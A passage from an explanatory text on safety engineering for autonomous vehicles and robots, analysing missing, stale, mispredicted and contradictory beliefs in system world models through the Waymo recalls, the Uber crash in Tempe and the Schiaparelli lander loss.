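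This describes what the cars did. At least four different states of the model could have led a car into a closed lane:

| What the model may have contained | Category | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No cones or closure signs | Missing context: objects not detected | Better detection |
| Cones, but no concept of a closed lane | Missing context: no suitable category | A way to represent closures |
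| An old record of the lane as open | Stale model | Fresher data on roadworks |
| The lane correctly marked as closed | None; the planner made a bad decision | A change to the planner |

The official explanations do not establish whether the cause was missing context. In June, after earlier incidents of the same kind, Waymo had recalled 3,871 robotaxis to change their software. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports 13 or more entries into construction zones. According to Quartz (2026), the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, said the software may have either failed to detect closure signs or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The first is missing context, while the second could happen with an accurate model. The filing, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, has "and/or" before the failure to recognise the construction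 zone, so both could apply to the same incident.

On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again does not separate perception from decision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a companion recall that day over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Those cars may have failed to detect the officer, had no category for the gesture, or recognised the gesture and moved anyway.

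The order of events is uncertain. Wilkins reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, a software update on 6 November, and three more cars in coned-off lanes a few days later. Sataua reports three cars near Burlingame on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, one of the dates is wrong, and an analyst needs the correct date to tell whether the update failed or had not yet reached the cars.

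A few more words in a filing can make a failure much easier to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers an earlier Waymo recall over flooded roads, describes a car that "may slow but not stop in response to detecting" a flooded lane. Since the car detected the water, it was not missing context, at least about the water itself, and analysts can look at how the car decides to respond.

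California will lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and other hazards. A regulator can set that condition without knowing whether detection or response failed. An analyst can likewise use the public record to write the hazardous scenario, in which a car on a freeway continues into a closed lane where people are working. To fill in the belief column, the analyst needs the car's logs, specifically the record of what its internal model contained for that lane when the car entered it.

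### Hazards without faults

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the intended function is safe if the systems carry it out correctly. The Warsaw accident is a counterexample from aviation. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases in road vehicles.

The standard attributes these hazards to two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in what the designers asked for, as with the uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either can have no effect for years until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it.

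In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the sudden braking is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is hurt depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether a car is close behind, and on whether anyone can control the situation.

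The same terms fit the Warsaw accident, although the standard does not cover aircraft. The crosswind and wet runway were the triggering condition, the test for whether the aircraft was on the ground was an insufficiency of specification, and the hazardous behaviour was keeping the reversers locked. Separating the flaw from the trigger lets a team both look for weaknesses in the test and list the kinds of weather in which aircraft land, checking the test against each.

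ISO 21448 has teams analyse hazards and their causes before they change the design. They then test the design in scenarios they know to be hazardous and look for hazardous scenarios they do not yet know. They continue monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. They aim to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before they deploy the vehicle. The standard acknowledges that specifications have gaps, but someone must still judge that the remaining gaps are tolerable without being able to list them.

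### Recognising the edge of the operational domain

Designers can avoid some of these gaps by restricting where and when the system operates. ISO calls the permitted conditions the operational design domain (ODD), and Hawkins and colleagues describe them in an operational domain model (ODM). With older machines, people enforced such limits. For example, a pilot could decide not to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system has to enforce them itself by default. It may have to refuse to start, and it needs a safe response if a sudden change in conditions puts it outside its domain.

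A system can recognize that it is leaving its operating domain only if its model includes the domain's boundary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops during heavy rain, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow. There is no clear moment when the robot leaves its domain, and it may keep working in snow while its model still records rain.

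If the robot cannot sense snow directly, the designers can use a proxy that it can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car with a limit on rainfall intensity. The car uses its automatic wiper sensor and treats the threshold for rapid wiping as the limit. That threshold is lower than the real limit, so the car stops before reaching the real one. The farm robot might treat any precipitation below 3°C as snow. It would lose some working time in cold rain, but waiting is safe in both rain and snow.

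Sensors are also noisy and slow, so designers leave a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of up to 20, might use a single limit of 12. More complicated domains are harder to simplify this way. Software that detects tumours may have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, which leaves a gap in its domain between 45 and 65.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that the system recognises the boundary in at least four cases: when it approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters. In each case they examine timeliness, accuracy and hysteresis, which makes twelve combinations. Hysteresis here means how long the system holds on to its last answer. For the farm robot, the failures might include these:

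| Property | As rain turns to snow | As snow turns back to rain |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Recognises snow only after ten minutes of driving on it | Resumes work before the snow has stopped |
| Accuracy | Takes snow for rain, or takes rain for snow and stops needlessly | Takes a gap between two snow showers for the end of the snow |
| Hysteresis | Keeps "rain" in the model too long after readings change | Switches to "rain" at one warm reading, then back again |

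The last entry can make a machine start and stop repeatedly. If the temperature hovers around 3°C, a robot with a single threshold could leave and re-enter its domain every few seconds. A better rule might stop the robot below 3°C and let it resume only after twenty minutes above 5°C. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing the system in this way to recognise the boundary early, and setting a minimum period outside the domain if many crossings are likely.

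Stopping needlessly can cause harm. For example, an autonomous ship might hand control to its crew in a wide channel that it could have navigated by itself, at a moment when nobody is ready to take over. Developers therefore have to examine false alarms as well as missed boundaries.

### What these checks cannot catch

Hawkins and colleagues accept that no system will recognise its boundary perfectly. They note that testing can only sample a complicated boundary, so they recommend adding simulation and analysis. Analysts can examine only the outside conditions they can imagine. If nobody had thought of snow, the farm robot's domain might have been defined by rain, wind and slope. The robot could then pass all twelve checks on each of those limits and still drive into a snowstorm.

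A simulation can omit the same context that the system's designers overlooked. ISO observes that a complete scene, with every entity in it, exists as a model only in simulation. The engineers who build the simulation know the ground truth because they wrote it. If they and the designers of the ground test both assume that an aircraft's wheels always spin up on landing, every simulated landing will pass.

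Boundary checks also don't detect missing facts when the system is well inside its domain. The Cruise robotaxi was on a city street, where it was designed to operate, so a perfect boundary detector would have correctly placed it inside its domain. Guidewords can prompt a team to consider omitted objects, but the team still has to think of which kinds of object might be missing.

Long test runs find some of what nobody imagined. ISO gives an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour as a possible target. Suppose that a triggering condition arises at random, on average once in every τ hours. The probability that it never appears in a run of T hours is

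P = e^(−T/τ)

A run of 100,000 hours has a 37% chance of missing a condition that arises on average once in 100,000 hours, and a run three times as long has a 5% chance. If a car has a hundred independent weaknesses, each triggered this rarely, the shorter run will leave an average of 37 undiscovered.

A good overall record does not rule out such weaknesses. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The cars still had the incidents in closed freeway lanes, and these recurred in the autumn after the company had made corrections.

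## Out-of-date models and wrong predictions

A system can act on a wrong model even when its sensors have recorded every fact it needs, because those facts may change after the measurement. Engineers can partly address this by having the system measure more often or having its software predict what has changed since the last measurement.

### The age of a belief

The age of a belief is the present time minus the timestamp of its newest update:

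A = t − u

where t is the time now and u is the time at which the sensor took the measurement. Suppose that a car's camera takes a picture every 0.1 seconds and the software needs 0.2 seconds to work out positions from it. Each position is already 0.2 seconds old when it enters the model. It goes on ageing until the next one replaces it, by which time it is 0.3 seconds old. In general, the age rises from D to D + T and drops back again, where D is the delay and T the sampling interval. If the software loses n pictures in a row, the maximum is D + (n + 1)T.

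If the car is closing on another vehicle at 20 metres per second, a track 0.3 seconds old is wrong by 6 metres. Doubling the camera's frame rate would reduce the maximum age only to 0.25 seconds, because most of the delay comes from processing. The age also keeps growing after the software decides to brake. If planning takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.2 to respond, the car starts to slow based on a position 0.6 seconds old and wrong by 12 metres.

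The calculation works only if the timestamp records the moment of measurement. If the software stamps each position on arrival, the timestamp leaves out the delay before arrival, and a belief that is 0.3 seconds old appears to be 0.1 seconds old. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a related problem with several sensors, whose readings may each be plausible but come from different moments. If a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second, a radar reading 0.05 seconds old and a camera reading 0.25 seconds old give positions 4 metres apart, even though both sensors are accurate.

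Software can make up for much of this by extrapolating. It takes the last known position and speed and assumes that the speed has stayed the same. If the other vehicle has in fact been braking or accelerating at a rate a, the remaining error is

½aA²

If a vehicle brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, extrapolating its position at constant speed gives an error of only 0.18 metres after 0.3 seconds, but 8 metres after 2 seconds. Extrapolation therefore works well for ordinary processing delays but poorly for long gaps between measurements. It also needs a good estimate of speed, which the software usually gets from a series of earlier positions.

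### Old maps, hidden objects and changing labels

A system's beliefs go out of date at different rates. On a detailed road map, most kerbs and buildings will still be in the right place a year after the survey. If a city has 12,000 road signs and replaces or moves each one about every ten years, about 100 of the map's sign entries will be wrong after a month, even though any particular entry is 99% likely to be right. Roadworks can appear overnight, so the same map may be useless for lane closures. A single expiry date for the whole map would therefore be too early for the kerbs or too late for the roadworks.

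Objects that pass out of sight cause a different problem. Suppose a child walks behind a parked van 5 metres long. At 1.4 metres per second, the child will reappear after about 3.6 seconds. If the tracking software deletes any object it has not detected for half a second, the child will be missing from the model for about three seconds. If the software keeps undetected objects for longer, the model may still show the child behind the van after the child has climbed into it. *Towards Safe World Models* describes both errors, discarding information before it matters and keeping it after it is no longer true. On a worksheet, the first would count as missing context and the second as a stale model, although one setting in the tracking software controls both.

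A third problem arises when the software repeatedly changes an object's classification. Molloy and McDermid point out that software can use an object's classification to predict its path, so a wrong classification can produce a wrong prediction. For example, a vehicle will probably follow its lane, while a pedestrian may cross it. If the classification keeps changing, the predicted path may keep changing too.

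### The accident in Tempe

The label kept changing in this way before the Uber accident that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Just before ten in the evening, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres per second, on a dry road with street lighting. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres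 away.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then usually assigned the object a goal based on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict a path. But when the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

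The car's data show how this affected the predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
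| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. If the lane was about 3.5 metres wide, she was moving at roughly 1.5 metres per second. The prediction made 2.6 seconds before impact, that she would stay where she was, would therefore be wrong by nearly 4 metres, more than the width of the lane, by the time the car reached her.

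*NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system safety mailing list, explains that discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions left the software without a reliable trajectory for her. The software therefore could not apply even a simple rule to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it was.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough to give the software a little history, and it still predicted movement along the lane. According to the NTSB, the predictions were also wrong because the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen the problem, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed this way. A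 worksheet would list the accident first as a wrong prediction and second as missing context.

When the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.5 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. Uber had also limited how fast the braking force could increase, so reaching 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 that remained. The software was also designed to wait one second before emergency braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour just before it hit her.

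These were flaws in the decision rules, and an earlier correct prediction would have made them matter less. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact, whereas an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators were among the contributing factors. The investigators treated the wrong predictions as an expected limitation of experimental software and criticised Uber for not managing the risk.

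Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second wait. When the company ran the sensor data from the accident through a newer version, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber tested all the changes together, so the result does not show how much difference the tracking history made. An analyst could still write a derived safety requirement from the accident: "The software shall continue to use an object's measured positions when its label changes."

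### Errors in sequence

Any one of the wrong labels in Tempe might have been harmless if the software had then settled on the right one. The SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds the timing of errors to the account of causes in ISO 21448. In STEAM, a hazardous error sequence is a series of errors that together lead to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern is a class of such sequences, such as all those in which the software fails to detect an obstacle for at least two seconds in total.

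Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It plans to brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop 5 metres short. It can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared if necessary. Whenever it fails to detect the vehicle, it stops braking and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until it is back to 15 metres per second.

If the detection failure comes at the start, the car continues at 15 metres per second. Its shortest stopping distance is 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14 metres, so it can go without detecting the vehicle for (117.5 − 14) / 15, or 6.9 seconds, and still stop in time. The worst moment for a gap is later. If the car detects the vehicle at first but loses it after slowing to 2.5 metres per second, about 8 metres away, a gap of just under 2 seconds is enough to cause a collision. At ten pictures a second, fewer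 than 19 missed detections during the whole approach cannot cause a collision, however they are spread. The calculation assumes exact measurements and instant reactions, so the true margin is smaller.

The proportion of missed detections is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show when the misses occur. In this example, the approach takes up to 15 seconds, or 150 pictures. If the tracking software can bridge a single missed detection, 75 misses in alternate pictures do no harm, but 25 in a row near the end can cause a collision. HAZOP teams can look for such patterns with the guidewords "late" and "intermittent".

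Engineers have to measure how often long gaps in detection occur, because they can't calculate it from the miss rate for single pictures. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and whatever hides a vehicle in one will probably hide it in the next. If each picture had a 1% chance of a missed detection, treating the misses as independent would put the chance of 19 in a row at 10⁻³⁸, which is far too low. In Tempe, a count of missed detections would have revealed very little, because the car kept tracking Herzberg until the crash and the harm came from changes in the label it gave her.

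Engineers can compare a perceived position with ground truth, but no ground truth exists for a prediction when the software makes it. STEAM therefore tests whether the prediction covers the plausible futures. Software that rules out a plausible turn by the car ahead has made an error, even if the car then drives straight on.

### Learned predictive models

Uber's engineers chose rules for goals and tracking history. Developers can instead train a neural network to predict what will happen next, given the current situation and a proposed action. Machine-learning researchers often call such a network a "world model". A planner can use it to compare actions before choosing one.

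To look further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the starting point for the next one, so errors can build up. Let e be the largest error it can add in one step, and L the growth factor, the most by which one step can multiply an error already present. After k steps the error is at most

e + eL + eL² + … + eL^(k−1) = e(L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply ke if L is 1. Suppose that the network predicts positions a tenth of a second at a time, with an error of at most 5 centimetres per step:

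| Time ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (10 steps) | 0.33 m | 0.5 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 seconds (20 steps) | 0.44 m | 1.0 m | 9.3 m |
| 3 seconds (30 steps) | 0.48 m | 1.5 m | 59 m |

The three networks look equally good in single-step tests. After 3 seconds, one may be off by half a metre and another by 59 metres. These are worst cases, and in practice some errors cancel out. But the formula also assumes that e is the same everywhere. *Towards Safe World Models* cites research that challenges this assumption, and errors are most likely to grow when the predicted future goes beyond the training data.

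A network can also predict objects that don't exist. If it has learned that cars often wait at a certain kind of junction, it may add a car to a hidden part of the view. The next step treats that car as real and may predict that it will pull out. The resulting scene can look realistic even if the network has not learned what causes what.

Unfamiliar conditions are difficult to recognise because the training data may include the scene but not the action. For example, a company may have thousands of hours of driving on icy roads, all of it by careful drivers who never braked hard. A network trained on this data has to extrapolate when the planner uses it to predict the result of an emergency stop on ice. Conditions can also change after training, for instance when a robot starts to carry heavier loads.

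The planner can make such errors worse by choosing the action with the best predicted result. Suppose it compares 20 routes that would each actually clear an obstacle by 1 metre. Its predictions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of half a metre. The route that looks best will then appear, on average, to clear the obstacle by about 1.9 metres. Confidence figures may not reveal the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that they can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans the planner selects.

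Developers can introduce further errors when they retrain the network on data from its own driving. If a test car proposes to keep going and the safety driver brakes, the record may pair the proposal with a safe outcome. A network trained on that record could learn that keeping going was safe, so the record needs to include the action the car actually took. Retraining can also make a network's predictions worse in conditions it used to predict well.

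Much of the evidence for these failures comes from simulations and measures of task performance. This evidence supports the explanations of how the failures arise, but *Towards Safe World Models* finds little evidence tracing them to harm in real use. The research does not yet show how often a wrong prediction by a learned model causes an accident.

### Freshness limits, time-outs and surprise signals

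A freshness limit is the greatest age at which a system may still use a belief. The extrapolation formula provides a way to set one. If the system can tolerate a position error of x metres, and nearby vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than a, then

A ≤ √(2x / a)

For an allowed position error of half a metre and an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the time limit is 0.5 seconds. Without extrapolation, the limit for an object approaching at 20 metres per second would be 0.025 seconds, because the object moves half a metre in that time. This is less time than the camera software needs to process a picture.

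A freshness limit works only if the value changes no faster than assumed. The survey drone in the earlier example had 15 metres of clearance above a crane, and its ground pressure reading expired after 30 minutes. If the pressure fell by 3 hectopascals an hour, the drone would be 12.5 metres too low after half an hour and would still clear the crane. At 4 hectopascals an hour, it would be nearly 17 metres too low, which is more than its clearance. An operator can also defeat the limit by re-entering the morning's figure at noon, which gives an old value a new timestamp. A freshness limit would not have helped in Tempe, where the car had recent measurements of Herzberg's position but lacked a usable record of the earlier ones.

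A time-out makes the system respond when updates stop arriving, for instance by slowing down. If it is too long, the car continues on old information, but if it is too short, the car may brake every time it misses an image, and the car behind may hit it. If the time-out simply deletes a pedestrian from the model, it leaves the same gap that the Cruise robotaxi's model had. A time-out does nothing if a faulty camera keeps sending the same image, because the updates still arrive on time.

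A surprise signal compares what the system predicted with what its sensors then measure, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. It could catch the frozen image if the car is moving, because the scene should change. *Towards Safe World Models* describes an experiment by Domberg and Schildbach in which such differences revealed unexpected forces on a small four-rotor aircraft. But a gust of wind, a late measurement and a command that the motors never carried out could all produce the same difference, so the alarm does not identify the cause. The alarm may also come too late for the aircraft to recover, and the experiment tested only detection.

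The comparison also needs a prediction that lasts until the next measurement. In Tempe, a surprise signal that relied on Herzberg's track would have had to restart each time her label changed. And if the same false belief affects both the prediction and the interpretation of the measurement, the prediction will match the interpreted measurement. The survey drone's software predicts a barometer reading of 1005.8 hectopascals and gets it, so there is no surprise, even when the drone is 25 metres too low.

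## Contradictions inside one system

If the survey drone had a radar altimeter as well as a barometer, its software could detect that the two altitudes disagree, but not which one is wrong. The software would still have to choose whether the drone should climb, descend or stay where it is.

Comparing beliefs in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose a car's model puts the vehicle ahead at 50 metres now and 50 metres a second ago, and gives a closing speed of 10 metres per second. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

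### Four kinds of conflict

Molloy and McDermid's lists of failures include four conflicts that can arise inside one vehicle. In the simplest, two sensors disagree. For example, a car's radar may indicate an obstacle ahead while its camera shows a clear road. The camera may have missed a pale lorry against a bright sky, or the radar may have picked up an echo from a sign above the road. Always relying on the same sensor would give the wrong answer in one of these cases.

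Perception can also conflict with the stored map. If road workers have moved a lane two metres to the left, the lane the camera detects will not match the one on the map. Usually the map is out of date, but the camera may instead be following old markings that the workers failed to remove.

Software can detect a contradiction between two beliefs only if both are in the model. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The cars had not recognised the signs, so nothing in their models contradicted a map that showed the ramp as open.

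A third conflict is between perception and a built-in rule. Waymo's cars have a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. They also have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they might be in the way and drove on. The rule was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before.

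If the car's software treated the school bus as the vehicle being held up, its beliefs were hard to reconcile, because the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave. If the car was holding up a different bus, both beliefs could be true, and only the rules conflicted. Waymo updated the software to prioritize waiting for the school bus over keeping out of the way, and every affected car had the update by 17 November 2025. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA is investigating whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

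Finally, the planner can override what perception has detected. Waymo issued a recall over flooded roads after such an incident on 20 April 2026, when, according to NHTSA, an empty car detected water and slowed down but still drove into it. If the planner treated every road on its route as passable, the car's internal model contained a contradiction. If the planner allowed for the water being too deep and proceeded anyway, the model was consistent but the decision was bad. The recall report does not give enough detail to show which happened.

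### Testing whether two readings agree

Two measurements of the same distance almost never match exactly, so software needs a test for differences too large to be ordinary noise. Suppose that a car's lidar puts the vehicle ahead at 40 metres and its radar puts it at 43, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 metres

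and the readings are

(43 − 40) / 0.71 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations apart. With normally distributed errors, two working sensors would differ by this much only about once in 45,000 comparisons, so there is probably another explanation.

Averaging the readings would hide their disagreement. The average is 41.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.35 metres by the usual formula. If the lidar is right, the true distance is more than four standard deviations from that average. The planner would be using a distance that matches neither reading but is marked as more certain than either.

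A lidar and a radar can report different distances even when neither is faulty. The readings may come from different moments, or the lidar may have measured the distance to a truck's tailgate and the radar the distance to an axle further forward. The software therefore has to make sure that both readings refer to the same object at the same moment.

The test also depends on the sensors' stated precision. If each sensor's true standard deviation is 1 metre, a difference of 3 metres between two readings is only 2.1 standard deviations and will occur by chance about once in 30 comparisons.

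Engineers then have to choose a threshold. At ten independent comparisons a second, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about every 37 seconds. A threshold of five would produce one about every two days, but it would ignore any difference below 3.5 metres, including this one. Requiring the difference to persist for several readings also reduces false alarms, but it slows the response.

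### The loss of Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars to test landing technology before a later mission. The lander crashed on 19 October 2016, although its software had detected a contradiction in time to prevent the crash. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of ESA's inquiry.

The lander calculated its attitude, the direction it was pointing, by adding up the rotation its gyroscopes measured. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander began swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. One rotation rate exceeded the maximum the instrument could measure, and the instrument correctly raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily in one direction at the maximum rate.

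Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that the saturation lasted about a second. By the end of it, the attitude in the model was wrong by about 165 degrees, which made the lander almost upside down in the model, although it was soon hanging nearly upright under its parachute. The engineers had expected the saturation flag to last only 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the project accepted the instrument. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter duration.

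About a minute after the parachute opened, the lander switched on its radar, which measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. The software converted this into an altitude:

altitude = range × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the axis and the vertical. With a range of 3.7 kilometres and the lander upright, the altitude is 3.7 kilometres. With θ at 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, and the altitude comes out at −3.6 kilometres, far below the ground.

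The software compared the radar measurements with its estimate from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had expected any such failure to come from the radar. They knew that the lander could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to use the radar data after five seconds even if the check was still failing. They had not considered that the estimated attitude might be wrong, and the software did not check whether the calculated altitude was physically possible.

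An altitude below the ground is also below the height for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it. The thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of the 30 that ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives as the plan. The software turned them off when the lander's energy fell below a set threshold. Per kilogram, this energy is

E = gh + v²/2

With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared and h at −3,600 metres, the first term is about −13,300 joules. The second term would be only 11,250 joules even at the lander's impact speed of 150 metres per second, so the total was negative. The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres for about 34 seconds, and on the way down it switched on the equipment meant for the surface.

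The inquiry found no sign of a fault in the gyroscopes or the radar. It also noted that the radar echoes contradicted the lander's attitude estimate, because a radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground.

A worksheet would list the Schiaparelli accident as an inconsistency. An obvious derived safety requirement is "The lander shall not release its parachute on the basis of an altitude that has failed a consistency check." The requirement also has to specify what the lander should do instead, because this prohibition alone would not have saved Schiaparelli. Mars has such thin air that a lander under a parachute still descends dangerously fast and needs thrusters to slow it further.

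### Responses to a disagreement

The simplest response is to reject impossible values. Molloy and McDermid recommend this for a forward-facing sensor that reports a negative distance to the vehicle ahead. They mention a medical device that was involved in two deaths, partly because it did not respond to impossible values. The Schiaparelli inquiry proposed similar checks that an altitude is not negative and does not drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second.

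Such checks cannot flag the readings of 40 and 43 metres, since both are possible. Some guideword lists have a separate prompt for such errors, "erroneous but credible". A yes-or-no signal has no impossible values, so these checks cannot catch its errors either. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction* describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors sent a brief false touchdown signal during the descent, causing the software to shut down the engines. To catch that error, the software needed to compare the signal with another belief, such as its altitude estimate.

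The limits used to reject implausible readings can also be wrong. Schiaparelli's engineers did not expect the lander to rotate fast enough to saturate the instrument. If they had programmed the software to reject saturated readings as impossible, it would have discarded correct evidence that the lander was swinging violently.

Two sensors that disagree give no majority, but with three the software can take a vote. If a third instrument reads 40.3 metres, the median is 40.3, and the reading of 43 has little influence. However, the third sensor adds cost and weight, and two wrong sensors will outvote a correct one.

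The software can also keep both readings and widen the uncertainty. Allowing two standard deviations on each side puts the vehicle ahead between 39 and 44 metres away, so the car can plan for 39. If the true distance is 43, the car keeps 4 metres more space than it needs, which does little harm. But which end of the range is safer depends on the hazard. A drone with altitude readings of 35 and 60 metres could assume 35 and climb 25 metres to clear a crane. If it was really at 60, it would end up at 85, perhaps in airspace reserved for other aircraft.

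Waymo's June 2026 remedy for construction zones included a response of this kind. According to NHTSA, the software now reduces speed when the car detects that it "may be" in such a zone. Slowing gives the car more time to gather evidence but does not determine whether the lane is closed, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn.

The last option is to fall back to a safe state. A car might stop at the roadside, and the drone might hover until an operator decides what to do. Stopping can also cause problems, as stationary robotaxis did for emergency crews in San Francisco. A company can also withdraw a whole fleet from troublesome conditions. After the flooding incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In November 2026 it stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, and it was still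 working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. This prevents further incidents on freeways, but passengers lose freeway service.

Schiaparelli could not stop in mid-air, so it had no safe state to fall back to. The inquiry recommended backup modes for landing with degraded information. For example, the radar could have supplied enough of the attitude to determine which way was down. Each mode needs extra software and tests, and the project was short of money and had already dropped plans for duplicate electronics.

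### When agreement proves little

Voting and cross-checks work best when the sources make their errors independently. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong at once is about 0.0003. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors have a common cause that affects all three. The probability rises to about 0.0012, four times as high. Adding two more sensors with the same weakness hardly helps, because the common cause still makes all five wrong with probability 0.001.

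The example also assumes, pessimistically, that incorrect sensor readings match. Independent errors often produce different wrong values, which a comparison can detect. A common cause is more dangerous because it can make every reading wrong in the same way. If fog makes two cameras miss the same pedestrian, both outputs show a clear road, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

Using different types of sensor removes some common causes, but sources can still share an error at a later stage. Schiaparelli's radar had two electronic units, one as a backup for the other. Either would have led to a negative altitude, because the software combined the radar measurements with the same wrong attitude estimate. A vote among three radars would have missed the error for the same reason. A second set of gyroscopes of the same design would probably also have saturated and kept its saturation flag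 set for just as long.

Analysts can look for such dependencies by tracing each belief back to the measurements and assumptions behind it. Schiaparelli's radar and inertial altitude estimates both depended on the gyroscopes, but its clock did not. When the software began to use the radar data, the expected landing was still 79 seconds away, so the timing alone made an altitude below the ground implausible. For this reason, the inquiry recommended comparing measurements with the planned timeline.

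Learned software can share errors through its training data. If two networks learn from the same labelled pictures, and nobody has labelled people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, both may misclassify them. Training one network on camera images and the other on lidar data may not help if the same people labelled both sets.

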